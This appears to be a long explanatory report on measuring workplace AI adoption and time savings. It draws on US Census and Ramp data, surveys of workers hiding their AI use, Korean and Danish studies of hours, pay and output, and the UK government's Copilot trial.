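Every measure with newer figures has risen. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. On 19 October, after an executive order, the Census Bureau changed its question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI and new examples such as forecasting and pricing. Willison wondered whether the new term would confuse respondents. The new wording had no obvious effect on the rate, which was 24.2% in the first survey to use it and 25.0% in the next.

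In the population survey, the share of employed adults using AI for work weekly reached 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Haltiwanger puts the survey's broader measure, any use for work, at about 43%. The executive survey's 78% is a single reading from November 2025, because the survey had included AI questions only once when Allen wrote in April 2026.

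The Census Bureau has also surveyed individuals. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that about 55% of workers said they used AI on the job, according to data the bureau published in August 2026. In the bureau's business survey that month, 22% to 24% of firms used AI. Firm size explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the supplement, firms where workers used AI accounted for 41% of employment. If that share had grown at the same pace as firm adoption since the winter, it would have reached about 51% in August, still below 55%. Either the firms are missing some of the use or the two surveys cover different people and different kinds of AI.

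### What the payments show

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, avoids the problem of wording by looking at what its customers buy. Its index counts a business as an adopter if it paid for any AI product during the month. The rate was 46.6% in December 2025, when the Census figure was 18%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that it had reached 55.9% by September 2026, in a sample of more than 85,000 businesses.

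A payment is better evidence than a manager's memory, but the sample includes only Ramp's customers. Firms that choose a young financial technology company for their expenses may well be quicker to buy AI than the average restaurant or farm supplier. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the September result as "more than half of all businesses", which these data can't support. The index also counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that has bought one for everybody, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product.

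*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October 2026, but a few heavy buyers can move total spending without any change in how many people use AI.

Ramp's data don't include free use. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts Google, because many businesses already get Gemini with their office software. It put Google's share at 4.3% of businesses in December 2025, compared with 36.8% for OpenAI. Personal tool use is mostly missing too. Ramp can see a ChatGPT subscription charged to a company card, but if an employee uses the free version or pays for it herself, her employer may be counted as not using AI, however much of her work she does with it.

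## Workers who do not tell their employer they use AI

An employer may not find out that an employee uses a free or self-paid AI account unless the employee says so. Survey estimates of the share of workers who do not tell their employer range from about a quarter to well over half. The survey questions differ considerably, and companies that sell workplace software ran or commissioned several of the surveys.

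### Who pays for the tools

In March 2026 the research institute Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Ipsos (2026) reports that half of the 373 respondents who had used AI for work in the past week had used only a personal subscription or no subscription. Another 33% had used a service their employer paid for or provided, 11% had used both kinds, and 5% weren't sure. For a group this small, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

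If the 35 AI users at the 100-person consultancy followed this pattern, the company's logs would record no AI use by 17 or 18 of them and only part of the use by another four.

The true share on private accounts may be higher, because Ipsos asked only people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. This excluded people who use AI for some work but mostly for personal tasks, and they are more likely to have free accounts. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that 38% of employed AI users on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer provided one.

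Epoch AI asked about this again in July 2026, in a survey of 1,103 employed adults, of whom 469 had used AI at least partly for work in the past week. Ipsos puts the margin of error for the whole sample at 3.0 percentage points, and for the 469 it is about 4.5. This time the answer options separated free plans from personal paid ones, but Epoch classified people who used several tools by their main one. A lawyer who mostly uses her firm's Copilot but also uses ChatGPT on her phone for awkward drafting questions would count as having an employer's subscription. The method therefore understates personal tool use at companies that have bought licences.

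Employees who use AI through a private account aren't necessarily hiding it from their employer. According to CNBC and SurveyMonkey's *Q3 2026 Quarterly AI & Jobs Survey* (2026), most companies still had no official AI policy in August 2026, so many employees had no rule to break and no obvious person to tell.

### What the 57% admitted

The best-known figure for concealment, often quoted as 57% of employees hiding their AI use, comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. Only employees answered the questions about work, and an article by the researchers in Startup Daily gives their number as 32,352. The article also presents another result from the same set of questions as a share of employees who use AI. If the 57% is also a share of those employees, it equals about 42% of all employees, since 27%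 said they never intentionally used AI at work.

The 57% combines two behaviours from a list that followed the words "At your work, how often have you…". They were "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "presented AI-generated content as your own". Anyone who answered "rarely" counts as a yes. The combined figure is close to the average of the two items, which had yes shares of 55% and 61%. It can't be the share who had done at least one of the two, because that would be at least 61%. If "rarely" counted as a no, the shares would fall to about 40%.

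Neither item mentions the employer. If a manager buys Copilot for the whole team and expects reports to go out under the analysts' own names, an analyst could truthfully say that she had presented AI-generated content as her own, even though her manager knew about it.

Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss* reports on a narrower question, asked by the payroll software company Gusto, about using AI without telling one's manager. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* cites a survey by the messaging app company Slack about whether office workers would tell their managers. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) describes an annual survey for the software company WalkMe. Atlassian, which sells collaboration software, presents its own research in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*.

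| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Had hidden AI use or presented AI content as their own, at least rarely | 57% |
| Slack | Would not tell their manager | nearly half |
| Gusto | Had used AI without telling their manager | 45% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | Had passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| Atlassian | Were not vocal about their use with manager and peers | about a quarter |

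Concealment may also be declining. In WalkMe's survey a year earlier, 48.7% had admitted to passing off AI work as their own.

Claims based on these figures tend to get stronger as people repeat them. In one case, a figure for worry appears to have become a figure for concealment. The Decoder reports from research by Microsoft and LinkedIn that 53% worried that using AI made them look replaceable. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites what appears to be the same research for the claim that 53% of employees do not tell their employers they use AI.

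Executives can also underestimate AI use when nobody is hiding it from them. McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees' AI use* compares two surveys from late 2024, in which 13% of American employees said they used generative AI for more than 30% of their daily tasks, while executives estimated that 4% did. Some of those employees may have hidden their use, but it's just as possible that nobody asked them about it.

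### Sixty percent and ninety percent

Employees who don't tell their managers that they use AI may still say so in an anonymous survey, and the national figure of 41% of workers using generative AI would then include them. That figure would be too low only if people also hid their use from researchers. They might do so because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good, even when nobody can trace them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suspect that this bias lowered their own figures.

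Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tried to detect underreporting through indirect questions. They asked 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and then about their peers' use. People who are embarrassed about a habit may deny it but have no reason to deny that others have it. Since every respondent is also somebody else's peer, the two averages should match if everyone is honest and well informed. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but their average estimate for their peers was about 90%.

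Suppose *u* is the true share of users, *h* is the share of users who deny it, and *e* is the number of points by which students overestimate their peers. Then

own use as reported = u × (1 − h) = 60%

peers' use as reported = u + e = 90%

Students estimated that 90% of their peers use AI, but only 60% said they use it themselves. These two figures are not enough to determine how many students use AI, how many users lied and how far students overestimate their peers' use. If students judge their peers correctly, 90% use AI and a third of the users lied. If nobody lied, 60% use AI and students overestimate their peers' use by 30 points. The figures are equally consistent with a true share of 75%, with one user in five lying and an overestimate of 15 points.

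To choose between these possibilities, Ling and colleagues showed the gap to another 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. The students mostly pointed to shame, and some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to laziness. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90%, while conceding that nobody has the records to prove it. But the 98 students knew no more about their classmates' habits than the first 338 did. If students tend to believe that everybody uses AI, they will naturally attribute a figure of 60% to lying.

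The survey's wording may also account for part of the gap. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes the second result as 90% of students believing that the average student on campus uses AI. If 60 of 100 students use AI and everyone knows it, all 100 can truthfully say that the average student does. This problem affects the questions about frequency less. The most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

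The Hechinger Report compares the finding with research showing that students often overestimate how much their peers drink. AI use is similarly visible on campus, where students see ChatGPT open on each other's laptops.

At Middlebury College, there was little gap between students' reported AI use and their estimates of their peers' use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 62.0% of 474 students there used AI at least occasionally during the semester, while students estimated that 64.5% of their peers used it regularly. The same paper cites a survey at Dartmouth College in which the gap depended on the task. For explaining difficult concepts, 66.4% of students reported frequent use, and the estimate for their peers was 72.3%. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%. The larger gap for essays could arise because students are ashamed to admit AI use that looks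 like cheating, or because they overestimate how much others cheat.

A third study, by Reiter and colleagues, used a survey method designed to reduce the bias. They estimated that 69% of university students had used AI for their studies and that 16% had used it in an exam or assignment without disclosing it, which is less than a quarter of the users. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that such methods can fail by confusing respondents or making a subject seem more sensitive, so the 16% estimate is uncertain too.

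Findings about students may not hold for employees. A university sets an essay to find out what the student can do, so using a chatbot can defeat the purpose and break the rules. An employer who asks for a report usually wants the report itself. Where employers encourage AI, Imas expects the bias to reverse, with people overstating their own use.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Workers have some grounds for expecting others to think less of them if they disclose AI use, even when their work is good. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) cites Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), who found that people who disclose AI use can come across as less competent or less motivated, and Schilke and Reimann (2025), who found that disclosure may reduce trust instead of restoring it.

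Atlassian asked nearly 1,000 American knowledge workers to rate a hypothetical colleague. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. They also rated such a colleague as ten times lazier, though that ratio could reflect a very low rating in the comparison group. The hypothetical colleague had no track record, so the penalty may well be smaller for someone whose work the rater has known for years. Even so, about three quarters of the workers in Atlassian's research were open about their AI use.

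Pride is another reason workers don't disclose their AI use. Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers in December 2024 and January 2025, all of whom used generative AI for work at least weekly. The sample excluded people whose employers prohibited AI, so fear of breaking a ban can't explain what they described. They saw the ability to remove signs of AI from a text as proof of their professional expertise. A lawyer, for example, can recognize and delete phrases no lawyer would write, which a novice would leave in.

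Hiding AI use also makes it harder to detect from outside. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that the word "delve" became less common once people recognised it as a mark of AI writing. Anyone who estimates AI use by counting such words will miss the users who have learned to avoid them.

Van Nuenen and colleagues used 1,250 short interviews about AI at work to examine what people hide. An AI system had conducted the interviews for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. With a language model's help, the researchers sorted the accounts by whether people obscured or tried to preserve what others could tell from their work. People let their voice or their ability to stand behind the content become obscure in 464 cases and resisted in 344. They were much less likely to resist when it came to their effort, attention or uncertainty, which they let become obscure in 822 cases and tried to preserve in 50.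 One software developer had AI do all the work on a project while appearing to lead it.

Many of these workers weren't actively deceiving anyone, since the researchers also counted those who let a false impression stand. But workers are most willing to leave unclear how much labour went into the result, and a manager needs that information to know whether AI has saved time.

Workers may also stay silent because they misjudge their clients. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed freelancers for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* and found that the most common practice was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could recognise AI-assisted work most of the time. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.11 out of 5. Four in five clients encouraged AI use in some form, so many of the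 freelancers were not disclosing AI use that their clients would have accepted.

Employees also worry that if they reveal a task now takes less time, their employer may give them more work or decide that it needs fewer people, a concern the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick described early on. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Workers who see that risk have little reason to tell their employer that AI saves them time.

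These motives affect output differently. An analyst who now writes a five-hour report in four hours might keep quiet to avoid being given more work. She then delivers reports at the old pace and spends the fifth hour on leisure, so there is no hidden output. If she keeps quiet to look more capable than her colleagues, she hands in extra reports, which the company sells, and her manager credits her talent instead of AI. If she is ashamed of looking lazy, she may spend part of the hour rewriting the text to sound like her, which reduces the time saved. The share of workers who conceal their AI use therefore can't show, by itself, how much output is hidden.

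### Tokens for their own sake

Some employers that once tolerated AI now demand it, which gives workers an incentive to exaggerate their AI use rather than hide it. *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts Financial Times reports that Amazon employees were "tokenmaxxing" to meet the company's AI targets. Tokens are the units of text in which AI providers measure and bill use, so employees can raise their scores by making the software process more text, whether or not anyone needs the result. Meta set up a leaderboard of AI users. Amazon scrapped its internal tracking in the spring of 2026 after employees set AI bots to work on useless tasks.

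In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 28.3% of American workers admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. Presumably some of them would also claim in a survey to use AI when they don't.

The effect on estimates depends on how much time the pretenders claim to save. Suppose 15 of the consultancy's 65 non-users say they use AI. If they report saving no time, the total stays at 77 hours but the average per reported user falls from 2.2 hours to about 1.5, which makes AI look less useful than it is. If they claim the usual 2.2 hours, the total rises to 110 hours, 33 of them false. If instead ten of the 35 real users deny using AI, the survey counts only 55 of the 77 hours saved.

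The two biases don't reliably cancel out, and one person can contribute to both. The Decoder points out that workers may prefer their own accounts where the company's tools track use. An analyst could send pointless requests to the company's chatbot to keep her recorded use up, then do her real drafting with ChatGPT on her phone. The company's logs would include the pointless requests but not the drafting, where AI saved her time.

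### Methods nobody can copy

When workers in a pilot's comparison group secretly use AI, the tool looks less useful than it is. The error grows if the workers who gain most from AI are also the ones who hide their use, which Van Nuenen and colleagues argue is likely. Earlier experiments found the largest gains among less experienced and weaker workers, who have the most reason to hide their use because their competence without AI is most in doubt. A company that asked for volunteers to describe their AI use would hear mainly from confident senior staff and could underestimate the average gain.

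Some of the benefit of AI never occurs because workers don't share what they learn. David Martin of the Boston Consulting Group told Rogelberg that fearful employees look for an advantage over their peers and are reluctant to tell those peers what they are doing with AI. The workers Xia and colleagues interviewed had learned from coworkers who shared what they knew, but these workers valued hiding their own use, which left others with less to learn from.

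Suppose one analyst at the consultancy has worked out how to cut a report from five hours to four, and ten of the 65 non-users could each save 2.2 hours a week by copying her. If she tells no one, the company misses out on saving 22 hours a week. Better statistics would not recover those hours, because her colleagues would still be doing the reports the old way.

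## Time saved without extra output in Korea and Denmark

Most estimates of how much time AI saves come from asking its users. The US Real-Time Population Survey first included the question in November 2024. Respondents who had used generative AI for work were reminded how many hours they had worked the previous week and asked how many more the same work would have taken without access to it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a third of users answered an hour or less and a fifth answered four hours or more. Users' estimates averaged 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. When non-users were counted as saving no time, the total came to 1.4% of all hours worked.

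The St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives the result for every quarter since:

| Quarter | Share of all work hours saved |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.41% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.62% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.81% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.75% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.00% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17% |

Most of the rise seems to come from more people using AI. The share of employed adults who used it for work in a given week grew from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. Dividing 2.17% by 39.2% gives about 5.5% per user, almost the same as the first result.

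In that last quarter, people used AI during 6.3 of every 100 work hours. By their own estimates, the work they did in that time would have taken about 8.5 hours without AI, or roughly 1.3 times as long. The economists calculated a similar ratio from the 2024 answers and point out that it agrees with the average from several randomised experiments.

The question is ambiguous for workers who use the time they save to rest. An analyst who needs four hours for a report instead of five can write ten reports in a 40-hour week instead of eight. Without AI, those ten reports would take her ten extra hours. If she writes only eight and relaxes for the remaining eight hours, the literal answer is zero extra hours, because without AI she could have written the same eight reports that week by not relaxing. But she might well answer eight, the number of hours AI saved her. Readers can't tell from the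 published average whether workers rested like her or produced more.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), Alexander Bick, one of the survey's economists, warns that the figures overstate productivity gains if workers use the time they save to ease up. He says the figures understate the gains if companies automate whole tasks and lay off the people who did them, because those people are no longer there to report a saving.

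The answer options run from less than one hour to more than four, so nobody can say that AI made their work take longer. This is a small problem. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers a similar question with more options, to which 10% of users answered that AI saved them no time and 3% that it made their work take longer. If those 13% had instead chosen the lowest bracket and been counted as saving half an hour, the average would be too high by about four minutes a week, plus whatever time the 3% lost.

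### What Korean workers reported

Asking about output as well as time might show how workers used the hours they saved. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked about both for South Korea's central bank. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 5,512 workers from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the workforce by occupation, age and gender. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had used it in the past week.

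Respondents reported their total weekly hours at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took. They also estimated their current volume of output relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

People who had used AI in the past week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of these users saved close to nothing, while a few reported saving more than 20%. Problem-solving and data analysis had the largest average saving, 11.8%, but some tasks, including handling customer complaints, took longer with AI. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of a user's savings.

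Workers who saved more time didn't report larger increases in output. The correlation between the two was 0.008, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure. A salaried employee often has a fixed amount to deliver, so she has little reason to do more if she finishes early.

### What a correlation of 0.008 can show

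A correlation shows whether two things vary together from person to person, so it can be zero whatever the average change in either. If AI had raised everyone's output by about 5%, however much time each person saved, the correlation would still be near zero. Suh and Oh don't report the average change in output.

The two questions also make a positive correlation unlikely. Suppose AI lets two analysts write a report in four hours instead of five. One still writes eight reports a week, so she reports eight hours saved and output of 100. The other now writes ten in the same hours as before, so she reports no time saved and output of 125. Their average output is up 12.5%, yet their answers are perfectly negatively correlated. Across thousands of workers, such pairs could cancel out people who both save time and produce more. This depends on whether respondents thought of the time each task takes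 or their total time on such tasks in a week.

Random errors in the answers pull the correlation further towards zero. Few people know exactly what they would have produced without AI. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of time answers × reliability of output answers)

where reliability is the share of the variation in the answers that reflects real differences between people. If half the variation in each answer is error, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.25. But to turn 0.5 into 0.008, more than 98% of the variation would have to be error, so carelessness alone can't explain the result. Some errors also work in the other direction, because an AI enthusiast may exaggerate both her time saving and her output.

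Suh and Oh also compare users with similar jobs and backgrounds, in a sample of 1,835. Each additional 1% of time saved was associated with no additional output, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32% to 0.32%. At the top of that range, a user who saved 10% more time than a similar colleague would have produced about 3% more, on average. This is fair evidence that people who cut their hours on a task didn't use the saved time to do more of the same work, and it supports the explanation that saved time never became output. It is weak evidence on whether AI raised output overall.

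More surprisingly, 36.1% of users said their output had fallen. Four in ten of them said this was because they weren't used to the tools yet. If the reported falls are real, AI has made a large minority of its users less productive, and the overall gain is smaller than the time savings suggest. But it would be odd for so many people to keep using a tool that reduces their output, and some may have misread the question. Suh and Oh asked about "individual output volume", so an analyst whose chatbot now writes a fifth of each report could have counted only the rest and answered 80.

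Motivated workers reported changes in output about three points lower than other users did. This also fits poorly with the leisure explanation, because motivated workers should be the most likely to turn saved time into output.

### Half an hour of rest

Suh and Oh infer the leisure by subtracting hours of actual work from hours at work. They estimate that AI raised the share of time at work that users spend not working by 1.3 percentage points.

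For somebody who is at work for 40 hours a week and works for 36 of them, a 1.3-point rise in on-the-job leisure is about half an hour a week. Saving 3.8% of the 36 hours would free almost an hour and a half. Leisure would then absorb only a little over a third of the saved time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the time went "primarily" to leisure. The rest may have gone to other tasks, or people may have gone home earlier.

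There is better evidence that workers like having the time, a benefit that productivity statistics don't count. Suh and Oh asked users how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Among users with the same change in output, those who saved an additional 10% of their time rated the change in their satisfaction about 0.4 points higher.

### Danish pay and hours

In Denmark, researchers can check workers' answers against official records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, accountants, lawyers, marketing staff and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2024, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The national statistics office linked their answers to monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December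 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out.

Humlum and Vestergaard calculate time savings from how often people use chatbots and how many minutes they save on each day they use them. They count the top bracket, over 60 minutes, as 90 minutes. A daily user in that bracket saves 90 of the 480 minutes in an eight-hour day, or 18.75%, and a weekly user saves a fifth of that, 3.75%. Savings averaged 3.0%, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing staff. This average covers everyone who had ever used a chatbot at work, so it should be lower than the American and Korean averages, which cover people who had used AI in the past week.

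Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% where it didn't. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. To remove such differences, the study uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

If both groups' pay grew by 8%, the estimated effect is zero, even though users still earn more. The estimates for pay, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals rule out average effects on pay larger than 2%, and the estimates for total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots are as close to zero and as precise.

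This precision is enough to rule out a 3.0% raise, which would match the average time saving, but not a raise of half that, or 1.5%. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users or among people who saved more than an hour on the days they used a chatbot.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains passed into their earnings. For a time saving of 3%, that is a raise of 0.1–0.2%. The main text of the 2026 version omits this estimate, but workers' own impressions are similar. Almost 98% of users said that chatbots hadn't affected their pay. Users reported an average effect of 0.05% where employers didn't encourage chatbots and 0.19% where they did.

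The records do show that users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out. Earnings for users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but these users were too few to move the average. This difference shows that the method can detect some changes.

None of this measures output. A consultancy that sells more reports because of AI can keep the extra revenue as profit while its employees' pay and hours stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether this happened. Flat pay is compatible with all four explanations for the missing gain, including that output rose but nobody attributed the rise to AI.

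Pay didn't rise even where employers encouraged chatbots and so must have expected people to use them. This counts against the idea that pay stayed flat merely because employers didn't know who was using AI, though they may still not have known how much time each person saved.

Humlum and Vestergaard also consider whether workers overestimate their savings. They doubt that this is the full explanation, because workers themselves recognise that their pay hasn't changed. This argument is weak, because people can know what they are paid and still misjudge how long a draft would have taken without ChatGPT.

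### What encouragement changed

Employers' attitudes had a large effect on how many people used chatbots and a smaller effect on how much users benefited. The table compares similar workers in the same occupations.

| | No initiative | Encouragement only | Encouragement, company chatbot and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot at work | 41% | 76% | 93% |
| Use one daily | 7% | 18% | 28% |
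| Users who save over an hour on days of use | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| Users with new kinds of tasks because of AI | 8% | 12% | 18% |

The 41% in the first column used chatbots without encouragement, a tool or training from their employer, so much of this was presumably personal tool use. About 70% of these users reported saving at least some time, compared with roughly 82% of users whose employers provided all three. Personal use therefore seems to bring most users some benefit, and knowing about this use would not by itself make the benefit much larger.

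Buying a tool without encouraging people to use it achieved less. Where employers only provided a chatbot, 57% of workers had used one, and those users were no more likely to report saving time than users at workplaces with no initiative. Where employers only offered training, users were less likely to report saving time than those at workplaces with no initiative. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some of these training programmes aim to prevent misuse rather than raise productivity.

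The comparison could understate or overstate the effect of encouragement. Encouragement draws in people who have less to gain from chatbots, which lowers the average benefit per user and hides some of the improvement for everyone else. But employers that encourage chatbots may be better managed in ways the records don't capture. Companies' age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so these differences matter little.

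### Where the Danish hours went

Danish users' accounts of how they used their saved time differ from what Suh and Oh inferred in Korea. Of those who saved time, 85% spent it on other tasks and 29% on more of the same task. Only 7% mentioned extra breaks and 6% leisure.

These figures are shares of people, who could give several answers, not shares of hours. Someone who did one small extra task and spent most of the saved time reading the news could truthfully report using it for other tasks. People may also hesitate to tell a government statistics office that they rest on paid time. The Korean method partly avoids this problem because respondents only had to report their hours. But if the Danish answers are roughly right, on-the-job leisure is a minor explanation in these occupations.

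The job site Indeed got similar answers from more than 80,000 people in eight countries in 2025. HR Dive reports that the most common use of saved time was other tasks and projects, and that over 80% of employed AI users claimed to save at least an hour a day. In the Danish study, however, 16% of users saved more than an hour even on days when they used a chatbot. Surveys can hardly establish exactly where the saved time went when their estimates of how much was saved differ so widely.

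Workers who move on to other tasks don't necessarily produce more work that a client would buy. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the new AI-related tasks that workers described and found that 42% involved producing content, ideas or analysis, 35% involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the way people work.

Many teachers now spend time detecting homework that AI wrote. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had additional work because of AI. If a teacher saves 20 minutes on a lesson plan and then spends them deciding whether a pupil wrote his own essay, she hasn't taught any more than before. Her gain is smaller than the time saving suggests, because AI also created the extra work.

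A lawyer who writes her firm's AI policy, or a developer who adapts a coding assistant to the company's projects, is building intangible capital. Also, 53% of Danish users reported that chatbots improved the quality of their work. Both support the explanation that the statistics don't include part of the benefit.

### Corrections by someone else

Time-saving surveys can miss work that one person's AI use creates for another. Suppose an analyst saves an hour by sending a colleague an unchecked AI draft, which the colleague then spends two hours repairing. In the US survey, the analyst would report the hour she saved, but the colleague would have no reason to mention the two hours, because the question is about her own use of AI. The survey would record an hour saved, although together they lost one.

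The BetterUp and Stanford researchers call such material "workslop", and The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports their estimate that it costs a large organisation millions a year. The total depends heavily on how often each recipient gets workslop, but the 40% figure is only the share of workers who receive any in a month. If 40 employees at the 100-person consultancy each received it four times a month instead of once, they would spend almost as many hours on it as AI saves the whole company.

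Workers use 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and substantially redo only 5%, according to a 2026 survey by Epoch AI. That could mean most of the output is good or that people don't check it carefully. In a survey by the software company Glean, 41% of workers passed on AI output they couldn't explain, which gives some reason to suspect the second. Glean gives the example of a worker whose code breaks overnight and takes up half of a senior engineer's morning. A senior engineer's hour usually costs more than a junior colleague's, so the company can lose money even if the hours saved equal the hours lost. Glean sells AI tools to companies and has an interest in making their current tools look inadequate.

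AI can also save time for someone other than its user. In Epoch AI's survey, 20% of respondents said AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The user may save no time, or even spend more, while the coworker gains time or the company pays contractors less. Asking users only about their own hours would miss this gain, as it misses the repairs.

The time spent correcting bad drafts supports the explanation that the gain is smaller than users believe, but there is no good estimate of the total time. The people who receive the drafts estimate how long corrections take, and they may exaggerate out of annoyance.

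### Fuller working days

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months, according to zhannahamilton in *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*. The workers took on a wider range of tasks and did more of them at once, which is close to the opposite of on-the-job leisure. Fortune (2026) reports that they also used their natural breaks to write more prompts, and that the researchers warned of burnout.

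If an analyst writes prompts through her lunch break and finishes an extra report, her measured productivity rises because her recorded hours stay the same. But part of the increase comes from her working harder, and her output per hour of actual effort may not have changed much. She could also truthfully tell a survey that the week's work would have taken longer without AI. In this case the official ratio overstates how useful AI is, whereas with on-the-job leisure it understates it.

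One technology company is much weaker evidence about workers in general than Suh and Oh's national sample. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work, has a larger sample. HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* describes the computer activity of 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations. Their working day became 2% shorter, while multitasking rose 12%, weekend work rose more than 40% and uninterrupted work fell to a three-year low. These are changes over time among all employees, and return-to-office rules or a busy year could have caused them as easily as AI. The 2% shorter day therefore doesn't confirm the 2.17% that American workers say they save.

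How people use the time they save probably depends a good deal on what their managers expect. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG (2026), 66% of frontline employees who regularly used AI said they got little or no guidance on what to do with that time. There is reason to be cautious about these figures, because BCG sells advice on this subject and the 42% who claimed to save a full working day every week reported almost four times the average saving in the US population survey. Still, an employee with a fixed quota and no instructions has little reason to spend a free hour on more work.

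Bick expects the gap between time saved and output to be temporary. He told the St. Louis Fed that companies will eventually notice what people can do with AI and demand more output. Workers who hide their AI use to keep the time they save can delay that, as can managers who have never measured how long a task takes.

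## British government trials of Copilot and what executives report

An employer that buys an AI tool for its staff knows who has a licence and can ask them about it. The British government did this on a large scale in autumn 2024 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. The trial's two official evaluations disagree much less about the time people saved than one might expect, given that ministers presented the first as a success and the second found no robust evidence that anyone had become more productive.

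### Twenty-six minutes a day

The trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), it gave licences to 20,000 employees of 12 government bodies, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey.

Respondents chose how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service replaced each answer with the midpoint of its range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes. That is 5.8% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, close to the 5.5% that American users report. The savings were largest for drafting documents, at 24 minutes, followed by 19 for presentations and 9 for communication tasks such as scheduling meetings.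 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

The people who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the 64% of licence holders who didn't answer saved no time, the average saving falls from 26 minutes to about 9. The true figure is presumably between the two.

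The Government Digital Service didn't measure output in the trial and had no comparison group. It states that it couldn't identify how people spent the time they saved. In a 2025 ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the government nevertheless called the trial a "landmark" experiment with a "robust methodology". Microsoft, which sells Copilot, converted the 26 minutes into nearly two weeks a year per person and called this "a significant productivity boost".

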